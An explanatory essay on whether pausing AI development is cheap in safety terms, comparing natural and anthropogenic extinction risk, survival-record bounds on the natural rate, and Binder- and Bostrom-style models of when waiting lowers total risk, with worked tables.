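# Natural extinction risk, total risk and the cost of an AI pause

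## The argument that waiting is cheap

An AI pause is a halt or enforced slowdown in developing more capable AI. Those who propose one mostly fear superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. They doubt that developers know how to align it, which means making it pursue the goals they intend. Their opponents reply that delay also does harm. How much harm it does depends on what else could go wrong in the meantime. The argument that waiting is cheap is flawed in its simplest form, though a corrected version is much harder to dismiss. The simple form holds that humanity has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for some 200,000 years and that nature is very unlikely to wipe it out in the next ten, so a pause would do little harm.

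### Kinds of catastrophe and rates of risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Such a loss could leave people alive, for example under a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but recovery may still be possible. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe. Whether it was also existential would depend on what the survivors managed to rebuild.

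Philosophers disagree about what belongs to "humanity's potential". *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a utilitarian who gives weight to all sentient beings has no inherent reason to prefer a future of biological humans to one of highly intelligent AIs. Someone who accepts this could think human extinction would be terrible for the people who die without thinking that most of the future's value would be lost. Under the definition used here, extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever comes after it.

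Natural risk comes from causes that do not depend on human activity, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and naturally arising disease. Anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Total risk combines the two. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. His estimate of total risk was 1 in 6, more than a thousand times higher, as reported in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

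Pauses last months or years, so the figures per century have to become figures per year. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, and the risk *P* over the whole period is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, which gives *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

When *P* is small, dividing it by the number of years is accurate enough. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century comes to one in a million per year, or 0.0001%. Division is less accurate for a risk as large as 1 in 6 per century, where it gives 0.167% a year and the formula gives 0.182%.

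Ord's total doesn't measure the risk in a paused world, because a large part of it comes from AI. There is also little reason to think that the AI risk is spread evenly over a hundred years. If the danger lies mainly in building the first superintelligence, it is concentrated around that time, and a yearly average describes it badly. Converting a risk per century into a yearly average is nearly harmless only for natural risk, since events such as asteroid impacts are about equally likely in any year.

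### What a pause can mean

Proposed pauses differ in length and timing. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds that, for many settings of his model, developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, and then pause briefly before full deployment.

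*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers a worked case for a pause of a year or two. The paper models a laboratory that holds its AI at one level of capability for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing.

Other proposals have no fixed end date. Bostrom notes that the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, and Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, would let development resume once regulators were convinced that training and deploying a given model would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), a post backing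 a later Future of Life Institute statement, proposes waiting until the risk of everyone dying, or of humanity losing control over the future, is very low, though not zero.

Two pauses of equal length can be very different policies. Barten and Meindertsma propose that governments ban training any model likely to exceed GPT-4, based on the computation its training requires, adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Developers passed that threshold long ago, so the proposal would now need a new one. The ban would apply first to companies in the United States and the United Kingdom, and later, by treaty, to other countries, including China. Regulation of computer hardware would follow. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, treats several of these elements as separable. A ban on training larger models might or might not include international enforcement, and it might still allow companies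 to produce chips, develop more efficient algorithms, and make existing models more capable after training. The essay also considers a pause based on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn.

How much of the danger a pause prevents depends partly on how many unpaused actors remain, meaning companies, states or groups that keep developing advanced AI while others have stopped. A national ban leaves many of them, while a treaty with inspections might leave few. People who call waiting cheap usually have, or should have, the second kind of pause in mind.

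### The argument in premises

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Natural extinction risk is tiny.
2. During an AI pause, humanity faces only natural extinction risk.
3. Therefore an AI pause costs almost nothing in safety.

The first premise is well supported. Ord told AlterNet that "the risk can't be that high from natural risks," because a species facing even a 1% risk every century would have been very unlikely to last 2,000 centuries.

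Premise 2 is false as stated. A halt to AI training does not dismantle warheads or close biological laboratories. AI systems already in use stay in use, and anyone who has not paused continues. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also includes a hazard from the model that a paused AI laboratory is holding. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 of exposure, or accumulated hazard, while the laboratory waits. That is a little under a 3% chance of catastrophe, compared with Ord's figure of one in a million for a year of natural risk. The 3% depends on the scenario's assumptions and has not been measured, but a far smaller number would still greatly exceed the natural rate.

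If the second premise were true, a thousand-year pause would carry a 0.1% risk of extinction, and almost any improvement in AI safety would be worth the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* draws the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, extinction is certain in the end, so humanity should eventually deploy superintelligence however dangerous it is. But at a risk of one in a million per year, the chance of extinction takes almost 700,000 years to reach one half. This objection to an endless pause is correct even with natural risk alone, but it matters for policy only because of the hazards that people have created.

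Hardly anyone writes the three steps down in this form. Ord, an obvious authority to cite for the first premise, also estimated the total risk at 1 in 6, and he does not draw the conclusion. Writers tend to assume the second premise without stating it. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a forum post from 2024, supposes that a five-year pause would cut the risk of AI ruin from 5% to 4% and concludes that this "would clearly be good". The post counts the preventable deaths of those five years against the pause and mentions possible political side effects, but it leaves out the chance that something other than AI ends humanity in the same period.

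*On extinction risk over time and AI* compares repeated gambles on extinction to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for prize money, and infers that people must refuse all such gambles from now on. In Russian roulette, a player who puts the gun down is safe. A commenter objected that a path to extinction may already exist and that AI merely changes its likelihood. The author agreed and changed the title, which had been "Is taking extinction risk reasonable?", though the essay had already allowed an exception for AI that convincingly lowered the overall risk. Bostrom makes the same objection to the roulette analogy, writing that the choice is not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". He prefers the analogy of a heart patient who must decide when to have a dangerous operation, while each day of waiting adds a small risk.

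### The stronger version

Someone who wants a pause can give up the second premise and lose little. The repaired argument takes in every source of risk:

1. Over the length of the pause, extinction risk from everything other than advanced AI, anthropogenic sources included, is small.
2. The pause lowers the extinction risk from advanced AI by much more than that.
3. Therefore the pause lowers total extinction risk.

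A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* wrote that the "risk of literal extinction for reasons other than AGI seems vanishingly small". The commenter grants that many global catastrophes have a moderate probability over several decades, and that some could disrupt civilization for millennia, but expects some people to survive. The commenter sees the nearest non-AI extinction threat as a biotechnology that is not yet on the horizon and would probably take many decades to arrive without AI's help. Even then, the commenter argues, extinction would not follow at once, just as large nuclear arsenals have existed for decades without a global nuclear war. The commenter therefore favours a coordinated pause at least as long as that biotechnology would take to arrive, provided that people use the time to work vigorously on alignment.

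The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had put the chance of doom at 50%, likewise called the other existential risks "relatively modest" in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Barten and Meindertsma cite *The Precipice*, where the estimate for AI exceeds those for climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a more careful, conditional version of the argument, in which delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

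Comparisons of this sort support the conclusion but do not establish it, because they set one level of risk against another, while the benefit of a pause depends on how much AI risk falls. If AI risk is 50% and is still 50% after five years of waiting, the wait has not improved safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes this explicit for a laboratory whose computing power is not growing, where a pause in which nothing is learned only adds exposure. With growing computing power, the paper's 12-month pause at the start reduces later exposure by 0.201, about seven times the exposure it adds. The second premise of the stronger argument is therefore a claim about what researchers and governments would do with the time, and the argument depends mostly on that premise.

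The post that supposes a fall from 5% to 4% shows how small the margin can be, since a five-year pause gains only one percentage point. If a successful superintelligence would end all other dangers on arrival, five more years of non-AI risk at 0.2% a year would cancel the whole gain, while five years of natural risk would cancel one two-thousandth of it. On these assumptions, whether the pause is worth having depends almost entirely on non-AI hazards that the natural rate excludes.

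The supposition about superintelligence matters too, and it favours pausing. Nuclear weapons will be dangerous over the next five years whether or not anyone trains a larger model. A pause adds to that danger only to the extent that advanced AI would have reduced it. If AI would have no effect on the risk of nuclear war, or would make it more likely, the danger from nuclear weapons is not a reason to avoid a pause.

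Defenders of the stronger version can call the non-AI risks small partly because they count only extinction and leave out catastrophes that humanity survives. This is a weakness in the argument, because a war that killed a third of the world's population would probably also destroy the treaty behind the pause, and the survivors might go on to build superintelligence with less care than anyone would take today. The war would then have added to existential risk, even though it did not look existential when it happened. Estimates of direct extinction risk leave out this added risk, which is hard to estimate but not zero.

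### Two meanings of "cheap"

So far "cheap" has meant that waiting adds little risk of extinction. It can also mean that waiting loses few lives and benefits, and a pause may meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Bostrom writes mainly about the second. He asks what timing would be best for people who are now alive and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He points out that some 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. By that measure, even a perfectly safe decade of waiting, with no wars or pandemics, would be a great loss.

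Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, answers that delay would lose lives, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". He adds that biomedical research can continue during a pause, with help from narrow AI built for the purpose, and that the dying could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. The first reply is decisive for someone who thinks, as he does, that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone. It is weak for someone who puts the risk at 5%, since on that estimate most of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have lived to receive cures from superintelligence. Brain preservation would help only if revival becomes possible, and no one has yet achieved it.

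The disagreement is partly moral. Two people can agree on every estimate of nuclear, biological and natural risk and still disagree about a ten-year delay. Someone who cares above all about humanity's survival over the very long run can accept the deaths that come with the delay in exchange for a small cut in existential risk, while someone who gives most weight to people now living may refuse that trade.

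## What the natural extinction rate measures

The premise that natural extinction risk is tiny rests mainly on how long humans have already survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that survival time to put an upper limit on the yearly risk. Survival time reflects both known and unknown hazards, because our ancestors had to get through all of them. There are no past extinctions of *Homo sapiens* to count, and adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards would leave out any that nobody has discovered yet.

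### From 200,000 years to a yearly rate

The method assumes that extinction has a constant rate *m* per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving at least *T* years is then

*P*(survive *T* years) = *e*^(−*mT*).

This is the continuous version of (1 − *h*)^*T*, and *m* and the hazard rate *h* are nearly equal when both are small. If *m* were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be *e*^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. If *m* were one in a million, the chance would be 82%. So humanity's survival so far is very strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000 and almost no evidence against one in a million.

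To get an upper bound, choose a likelihood *L* below which a rate counts as ruled out, and solve *e*^(−*mT*) = *L*:

*m* = ln(1/*L*) / *T*.

With *L* = 10% and *T* = 200,000, this gives 2.30 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. With *L* = one in a million it gives 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. (Strictly, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues measure each likelihood relative to that of a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year. Survival is 99.8% likely at that rate, so the adjustment hardly matters.)

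The 10% means that a species facing a rate of 1 in 87,000 would last this long one time in ten. It does not mean that the true rate has a 90% chance of being lower, because that probability also depends on what one believed beforehand. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that someone who initially strongly favoured high rates could still end up with an estimate above the bound.

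The bound also depends on when the record starts. The 200,000-year figure comes from fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia, and earlier starting dates give tighter bounds.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Bound at 10% likelihood | Bound at one-in-a-million likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
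| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

If the extinction rate varied, the same calculation bounds its average over the whole period. That bound applies to today's risk only if today's rate is no higher than the average.

### Checks against other species and known disasters

If the bound is sound, similar species should not die out much faster than it allows. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per species each year, and other estimates are much lower. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median duration for species of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction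 for gaps in the fossil record. These figures agree with the bounds based on 200,000 years of human survival, but less well with the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000, because the highest mammal rate is above it.

The authors also looked at how often potentially lethal disasters happen. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Mass extinctions have happened once every 30 million years on average, counting 18 over the past 541 million years instead of only the five largest.

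Supervolcanic eruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, occur once every 17,000 years by one estimate. That is far more often than the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, so the bound would be wrong if such eruptions usually killed everyone. (The paper puts their rate above even the looser bound, though 1 in 17,000 is slightly below 1 in 14,000.) The largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago in Indonesia, and human communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. Most other great apes show no population crash from that time either, which makes it harder to argue that humans survived through extraordinary luck.

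### The objection from surviving observers

A species can measure its own survival record only if it has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that a long record therefore gives "a false sense of security". Suppose something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years. A few planets would escape by luck, and all observers would live on those planets. Similarly, if a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that measures its own record will find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous its past was.

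Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply by modelling how long it takes a species to become capable of studying its own past. In their simplest model, this happens by chance at a constant rate per year. The correction is largest when that rate is extremely low, in which case the likelihood of surviving *T* years changes from *e*^(−*mT*) to (1 + *mT*)*e*^(−*mT*). The 10% bound loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million bound from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The effect is small because, in dangerous worlds, the species able to study their past would mostly be young. With an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the rare species that did develop science would typically have done so within about 1,000 years and would find a record of that length, so a record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

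The reply fails if science always takes 195,000 years to develop, because then only the last 5,000 years of the record carry any information. The paper finds this assumption implausible because it treats early observers as practically impossible. Defending an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year means accepting that humans had about a 2 in a billion chance of surviving this long by the formula (the paper gives 1 in 200 million), and that science was even less likely to develop early. Archaeological evidence counts against this, as some African communities were producing art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

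Thomas thinks no correction is needed. The worry often takes the form of a toy model, as in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), where a catastrophe strikes with probability *P* and humans survive it with probability *Q*. In Thomas's example, the catastrophe is an eruption, *P* is 50% in each period and *Q* is 10%. Survivors would find eruptions in only 1 of every 11 past periods, and would seem to underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. But each period would also carry a 45% chance of extinction, so people would almost never survive for many periods. A long history of survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. He would say the same if science could arise only after a fixed delay. People who discover that their species needed 200,000 years to reach this point, and that it got there, have learned that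 extinction is uncommon, and an outside observer would infer the same from the same fossils.

Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence. Ord said in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* that he does not actively use such reasoning in his book, but that some theories of it would challenge parts of what he says. The dispute changes the figures for the bound by less than a factor of two unless one accepts both that the delay is nearly fixed and that it provides no information.

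Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem for catastrophes that permanently sterilise or destroy a planet. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet Earth formed some 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such events strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. Their estimate doesn't cover a disaster that killed every human but left other species alive.

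### Why Ord's figure is lower

A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.11% per century, more than eleven times Ord's 1 in 10,000. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, Ord is extremely confident, based on the same record, that natural risk is below 0.34% per century, and his best guess is that it is below 0.05%. If the risk had been 0.34%, humans would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 2,000 centuries.

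These are upper bounds, while the 1 in 10,000 is Ord's estimate of the risk. A survival record cannot lower an upper bound much below one divided by the record's length, even if the true risk is zero. Justifying a lower figure requires other evidence. Ord told 80,000 Hours that humans spent about 130,000 of their 200,000 years on a single continent, where one regional change of climate might have wiped them out. They now live on many continents, with more kinds of crops and better technology. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, the risk is about one in a million per century if only mass extinctions threaten a species this widespread.

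Astronomical observations lower some of the individual estimates further. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across hits Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers think they have found all four that come near Earth's orbit, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this makes the risk for this century about a hundredth of the average. His estimates are one in a million for asteroids and comets together, one in a billion for exploding stars and 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. Supervolcanoes therefore account for nearly all of his estimate of total natural risk.

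The survival record supports that part of the total less than it appears to. Ord's figure covers more than extinction, and *Summary of The Precipice* attributes most of the supervolcano risk to a permanent collapse of civilisation. Civilisation did not exist for most of the past 200,000 years. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and applying the same formula to a record of that length rules out only rates above about 1 in 5,200 a year. Ord's figure is a judgement informed by several kinds of evidence, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

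He also leaves naturally arising pandemics out of the natural total and lists them separately, because crowding and travel may have made them more dangerous than they were for our ancestors. The record still constrains estimates of these partly natural risks a little. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 on their tightest bound.

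### Eighty-one years of nuclear weapons

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, from 1945 to 2026. At the same 10% likelihood, the formula gives *m* = 2.30 / 81, so survival rules out only extinction rates above about 2.8% a year. This bound is about 2,500 times looser than 1 in 87,000 because the record is shorter by the same factor.

The 2.8% is a weak upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. At that rate, extinction within a century would be about 94% likely, and hardly anyone believes the risk is that high. Survival also does little to distinguish between the rates that people do find plausible. If nuclear weapons carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving the 81 years. At one in a million each year, the chance would have been 99.99%. The two rates differ a thousandfold, yet survival is only 1.08 times as likely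 under the lower one. Survival alone therefore gives someone who thought 0.1% a year reasonable in 1945 almost no reason to change their mind.

The assumption of a steady rate is also much harder to defend here. The United States had a handful of nuclear bombs in 1945, and several countries now have large arsenals. The formula bounds the average danger over those years, but the danger in the years ahead is what matters for a pause. The risk in a single year can also be far above the natural rate without contradicting the bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, which they assume rather than show, the risk that year was more than four times their loosest natural bound, and still far below 2.8%.

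Newer technologies have even shorter records. For a hazard that is four years old, the formula excludes only risks above about 44% a year. Superintelligence has no record to put into the formula because nobody has built it. The 1 in 87,000 figure applies only to hazards that were present throughout the 200,000 years, at a rate that has stayed steady or fallen since. It doesn't cover advanced AI or engineered pathogens, which are new, although people sometimes propose the historical extinction rate as the starting point for any estimate of AI risk.

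None of this shows that the newer risks are high. Ord made this point to 80,000 Hours, adding that whatever resilience brought humans through past disasters might help a little with new ones. In the summary of his talk *Will we cause our own extinction?*, Ord (2015) called it very difficult to put either an upper or a lower bound on extinction risk from human causes. Humans have survived another eleven years with nuclear weapons since then, but that record would need to be thousands of times longer to match our record of surviving natural risks.

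## When another year of waiting lowers total risk

A nuclear arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists, whereas launching the first superintelligence is dangerous mainly at the time of the launch, whenever that is. A one-year pause therefore adds a year in which someone might use the arsenal, but it also gives researchers another year to make the launch safer. Total risk falls if the pause reduces the risk from the launch by more than the risk added by the extra year.

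### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as building the first superintelligence. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about *The Precipice*, said that people need to meet state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible.

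Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless someone deflects it. That is a reason to end the exposure soon. A transition risk creates no general presumption for or against postponement, because the danger starts only when the transition does.

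*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* expresses the difference as a sum. Let *F* stand for the capability of the most advanced AI, rising from 0 to 1 over the period of interest. If nobody learns anything about safety on the way, the accumulated hazard is

*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*) *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*.

Here *h* is the state hazard per month at each level of capability, *t*′ is the time spent per unit of capability, and *k* is the hazard of each further gain in capability. Developing AI at half the speed doubles the first integral and leaves the second unchanged. A delay therefore lowers transition risk only if people use it to learn something or build institutions that make each later step less dangerous.

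Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same reasoning to technology in general. Their first model includes only state risk, with a yearly hazard that depends on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then generally lowers long-run risk, even if it raises near-term risk, because the world spends fewer years at each dangerous level. They treat transition risk in a separate model, where each new technology brings a danger that disappears once the technology is established. A pause on AI would keep the world in its present state for longer, which generally raises long-run risk in the first model, so any argument for the pause has to rest on transition risk.

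Some state risks are anthropogenic. The risk of nuclear war accumulates year by year, and so does the risk that someone releases an engineered pathogen. The forum entry notes that state risks tend to be natural and transition risks anthropogenic, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because anthropogenic risk is much larger than natural risk. The correlation is too loose to give that inference much support. Counting only natural hazards as state risk is also the mistake in the simple argument for a pause.

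Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before superintelligence were low relative to the transition risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from a reading group on his book, this was a large part of why he considered rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable. The post also summarises objections from one reader, Kenzi Amodei, who appealed to the Great Filter, the hypothesis that some obstacle prevents nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. If the obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, the present state may be more dangerous than it looks. How long to wait depends on how fast the transition risk falls while the state risk accumulates, and neither position settles this because both compare only the sizes of the two risks.

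### Deriving the rule

Suppose people can launch superintelligence now or after waiting *T* years. Let *b* be the yearly hazard while they wait, from every source other than the launch. Let *b*₁ be the yearly hazard that remains after a successful transition, and let *p*(*T*) be the risk that a transition after *T* years ends in catastrophe. For simplicity, take *b* and *b*₁ as constant.

To survive until some distant date, *D* years from now, humanity has to get through the wait, the transition and the remaining years:

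*P*(survive *D* years) = *e*^(−*bT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*)) × *e*^(−*b*₁(*D* − *T*)).

Collecting the terms that contain *T* gives

*P*(survive *D* years) = *e*^(−*b*₁*D*) × *e*^(−(*b* − *b*₁)*T*) × (1 − *p*(*T*)).

The first factor is the same however long people wait, so any date after the transition gives the same answer. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to *T* shows that more waiting raises the chance of survival as long as

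−*p*′(*T*) / (1 − *p*(*T*)) > *b* − *b*₁.

The term −*p*′(*T*) on the left is the rate at which transition risk is falling. Dividing it by the chance of success gives the proportional increase, per year of waiting, in humanity's chance of getting through the transition. The right side is the loss from waiting that year. The derivation is in terms of survival, but it also works for all existential catastrophes if *b*, *b*₁ and *p* include those that leave people alive.

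The hazard added by a pause is the part that superintelligence would have removed. Suppose the yearly hazard *b* is 1% and a successful superintelligence would reduce it to a *b*₁ of 0.6%. A year's delay then adds 0.4 percentage points, because humanity would have faced the other 0.6% in any case. Natural risk alone is too narrow a measure of this added hazard. Total risk is too broad, because it includes the transition risk, which a pause postpones, and any hazards that superintelligence would not remove. If supervolcanoes would be just as dangerous afterwards, for example, they contribute equally to *b* and *b*₁ and cancel when we subtract.

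People disagree about how much superintelligence would reduce the other hazards, and *p* may not fall. Bostrom lists ways a pause could make the eventual launch more dangerous. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers, or hardware might improve so much during the pause that AI advances explosively afterwards. In either case the left side of the inequality could be negative, and each extra year would then do harm unless the hazard remaining after the transition were even higher.

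*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* generalises that delay tends to lower total risk when AI risk is high relative to the other risks. The rule also explains this. Suppose safety work removes a fixed proportion *r* of the remaining transition risk *p* each year. The left side, which is the benefit of waiting a year, becomes *rp*/(1 − *p*), and this grows with *p*. If *r* is 5%, the benefit is 0.56% when *p* is 10%, and 5% when *p* is 50%.

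### Binder's model and two relatives

With *b*₁ set to zero, this is the rule from Damon Binder's 2021 paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Both Bostrom and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* credit him. Binder assumes that people can build superintelligence whenever they choose, and that humanity then achieves its full potential if the system is aligned and goes extinct otherwise. The only goal is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, and the model leaves out mediocre futures and those with vast suffering. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of alignment has fallen to the background extinction rate.

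Setting *b*₁ to zero favours an early launch because it assumes that a successful superintelligence would end every other danger. Keeping *b*₁ in the rule allows for the possibility that a successful superintelligence would end only some of them.

When transition risk falls by a constant proportion *r* each year, the rule gives a threshold:

*p*\* = (*b* − *b*₁) / (*b* − *b*₁ + *r*).

People should wait while the transition risk is above *p*\* and launch once it is below. In Binder's illustration, the transition risk falls by 10% a year and the background rate is 0.1%, so *p*\* is about 1%. He wrote that he was surprised at how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

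Binder was more worried about actors who care mainly about their own survival. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole. If its own hazard is 1% a year, its threshold for launching is a transition risk of about 9%, and it will launch long before humanity should want it to. Binder infers that spreading a safety technique can increase existential risk. For example, a technique that cuts the transition risk from 12% to 8% could lead the government to launch while the risk is still far above humanity's threshold.

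Without the technique, the government in the model would still have launched about three years later, once ordinary progress had lowered the risk to 9%. The technique therefore does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have prevented that later launch.

Bostrom uses almost the same formula for a different purpose. He maximises the expected remaining years of life of people who are now alive, so the hazard while waiting is their ordinary death rate. He sets it at 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average, and has it drop to about 0.07%, or 1,400 years, after a successful launch. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are these two death rates and *r* is the annual rate at which safety improves, the threshold is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). It comes to about 32% when *r* is 5%. Someone who starts with a transition risk of 10% should therefore launch at once by Bostrom's standard,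 but might wait for decades by Binder's. The answers differ because Bostrom counts deaths from age and disease during the wait, while Binder counts only threats to humanity as a whole.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the idea to a pause partway through development. A short pause lowers total hazard when *mA* > *w*, where *A* is the accumulated hazard still ahead, *m* is the fraction of *A* that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the monthly hazard during the pause. This agrees with the rule above when *b*₁ is zero, because the chance of getting through a hazard of *A* is *e*^(−*A*), which grows at a proportional rate of *mA* when *A* shrinks at rate *m*. The paper leaves wars and pandemics out of *w*.

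The paper's scenario starts with *A* = 1.386, equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and with *m* = 0.086. A month of waiting lowers later hazard by about 0.119 and adds 0.00235, so the reduction is about fifty times the increase. By month 15.9 of an 18-month development period, waiting adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is itself dangerous and less hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

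Bostrom instead expects the best time to pause to come late, once AGI exists. Until then, safety researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have the real system, he thinks they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work, which should make progress very rapid for a brief period. In that case, another year of waiting might fail the test now but pass it easily later. The test covers only the next stretch of time, so failing it now doesn't count against every future pause.

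### A worked example

Some stipulated numbers show how much depends on *b*. Let the transition risk start at 10% and fall at a continuous rate of 5% a year, so that *p*(*T*) = 0.10 *e*^(−0.05*T*), and let *b*₁ be zero. None of these is an estimate. The best delay is

*T*\* = (1/0.05) × ln(0.10 × (*b* + 0.05) / *b*),

or zero if this is negative.

| Yearly hazard while waiting | Best delay | Transition risk at launch | Risk from the wait | Total risk |
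|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (the natural rate) | 170 years | 0.002% | 0.017% | 0.019% |
| 0.1% | 33 years | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.5% | 2 years | 9.1% | 0.9% | 9.95% |
| 1% | none | 10% | none | 10% |

With the natural extinction rate as the annual hazard, the best pause is 170 years. At 0.1% a year, a thousand times the natural rate, the best pause is about a fifth as long, and at 1% no pause lowers total risk. The cut-off is 0.56% a year because, when the transition risk is 10%, the first year of safety progress lowers that risk by 0.56 percentage points. Just below the cut-off, a pause helps very little. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, for example, the best pause lowers total risk by only 0.05 percentage points.

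The example assumes that superintelligence would end every other danger. If it removed only half of a 0.1% hazard, the best delay would grow from 33 to 46 years.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, and the longest delays come in between. If the hazard stays at 0.1% and the transition risk falls by 50% a year instead of 5%, the best delay shrinks to about 8 years, because the safety work is soon done. At 1% a year, the best delay is just under 10 years, because waiting reduces the transition risk so slowly, and below about 0.9% a year it is zero. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his tables.

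The next table uses the same assumptions to give total risk for pauses of fixed length. It shows how much harm it does to mistake the natural rate for the whole hazard.

| Length of pause | Hazard 0.0001% a year | Hazard 0.1% a year | Hazard 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 9.6% | 9.96% |
| 10 years | 6.1% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| 30 years | 2.2% | 5.1% | 15.8% |
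| 100 years | 0.08% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 170 years | 0.02% | 15.6% | 57% |

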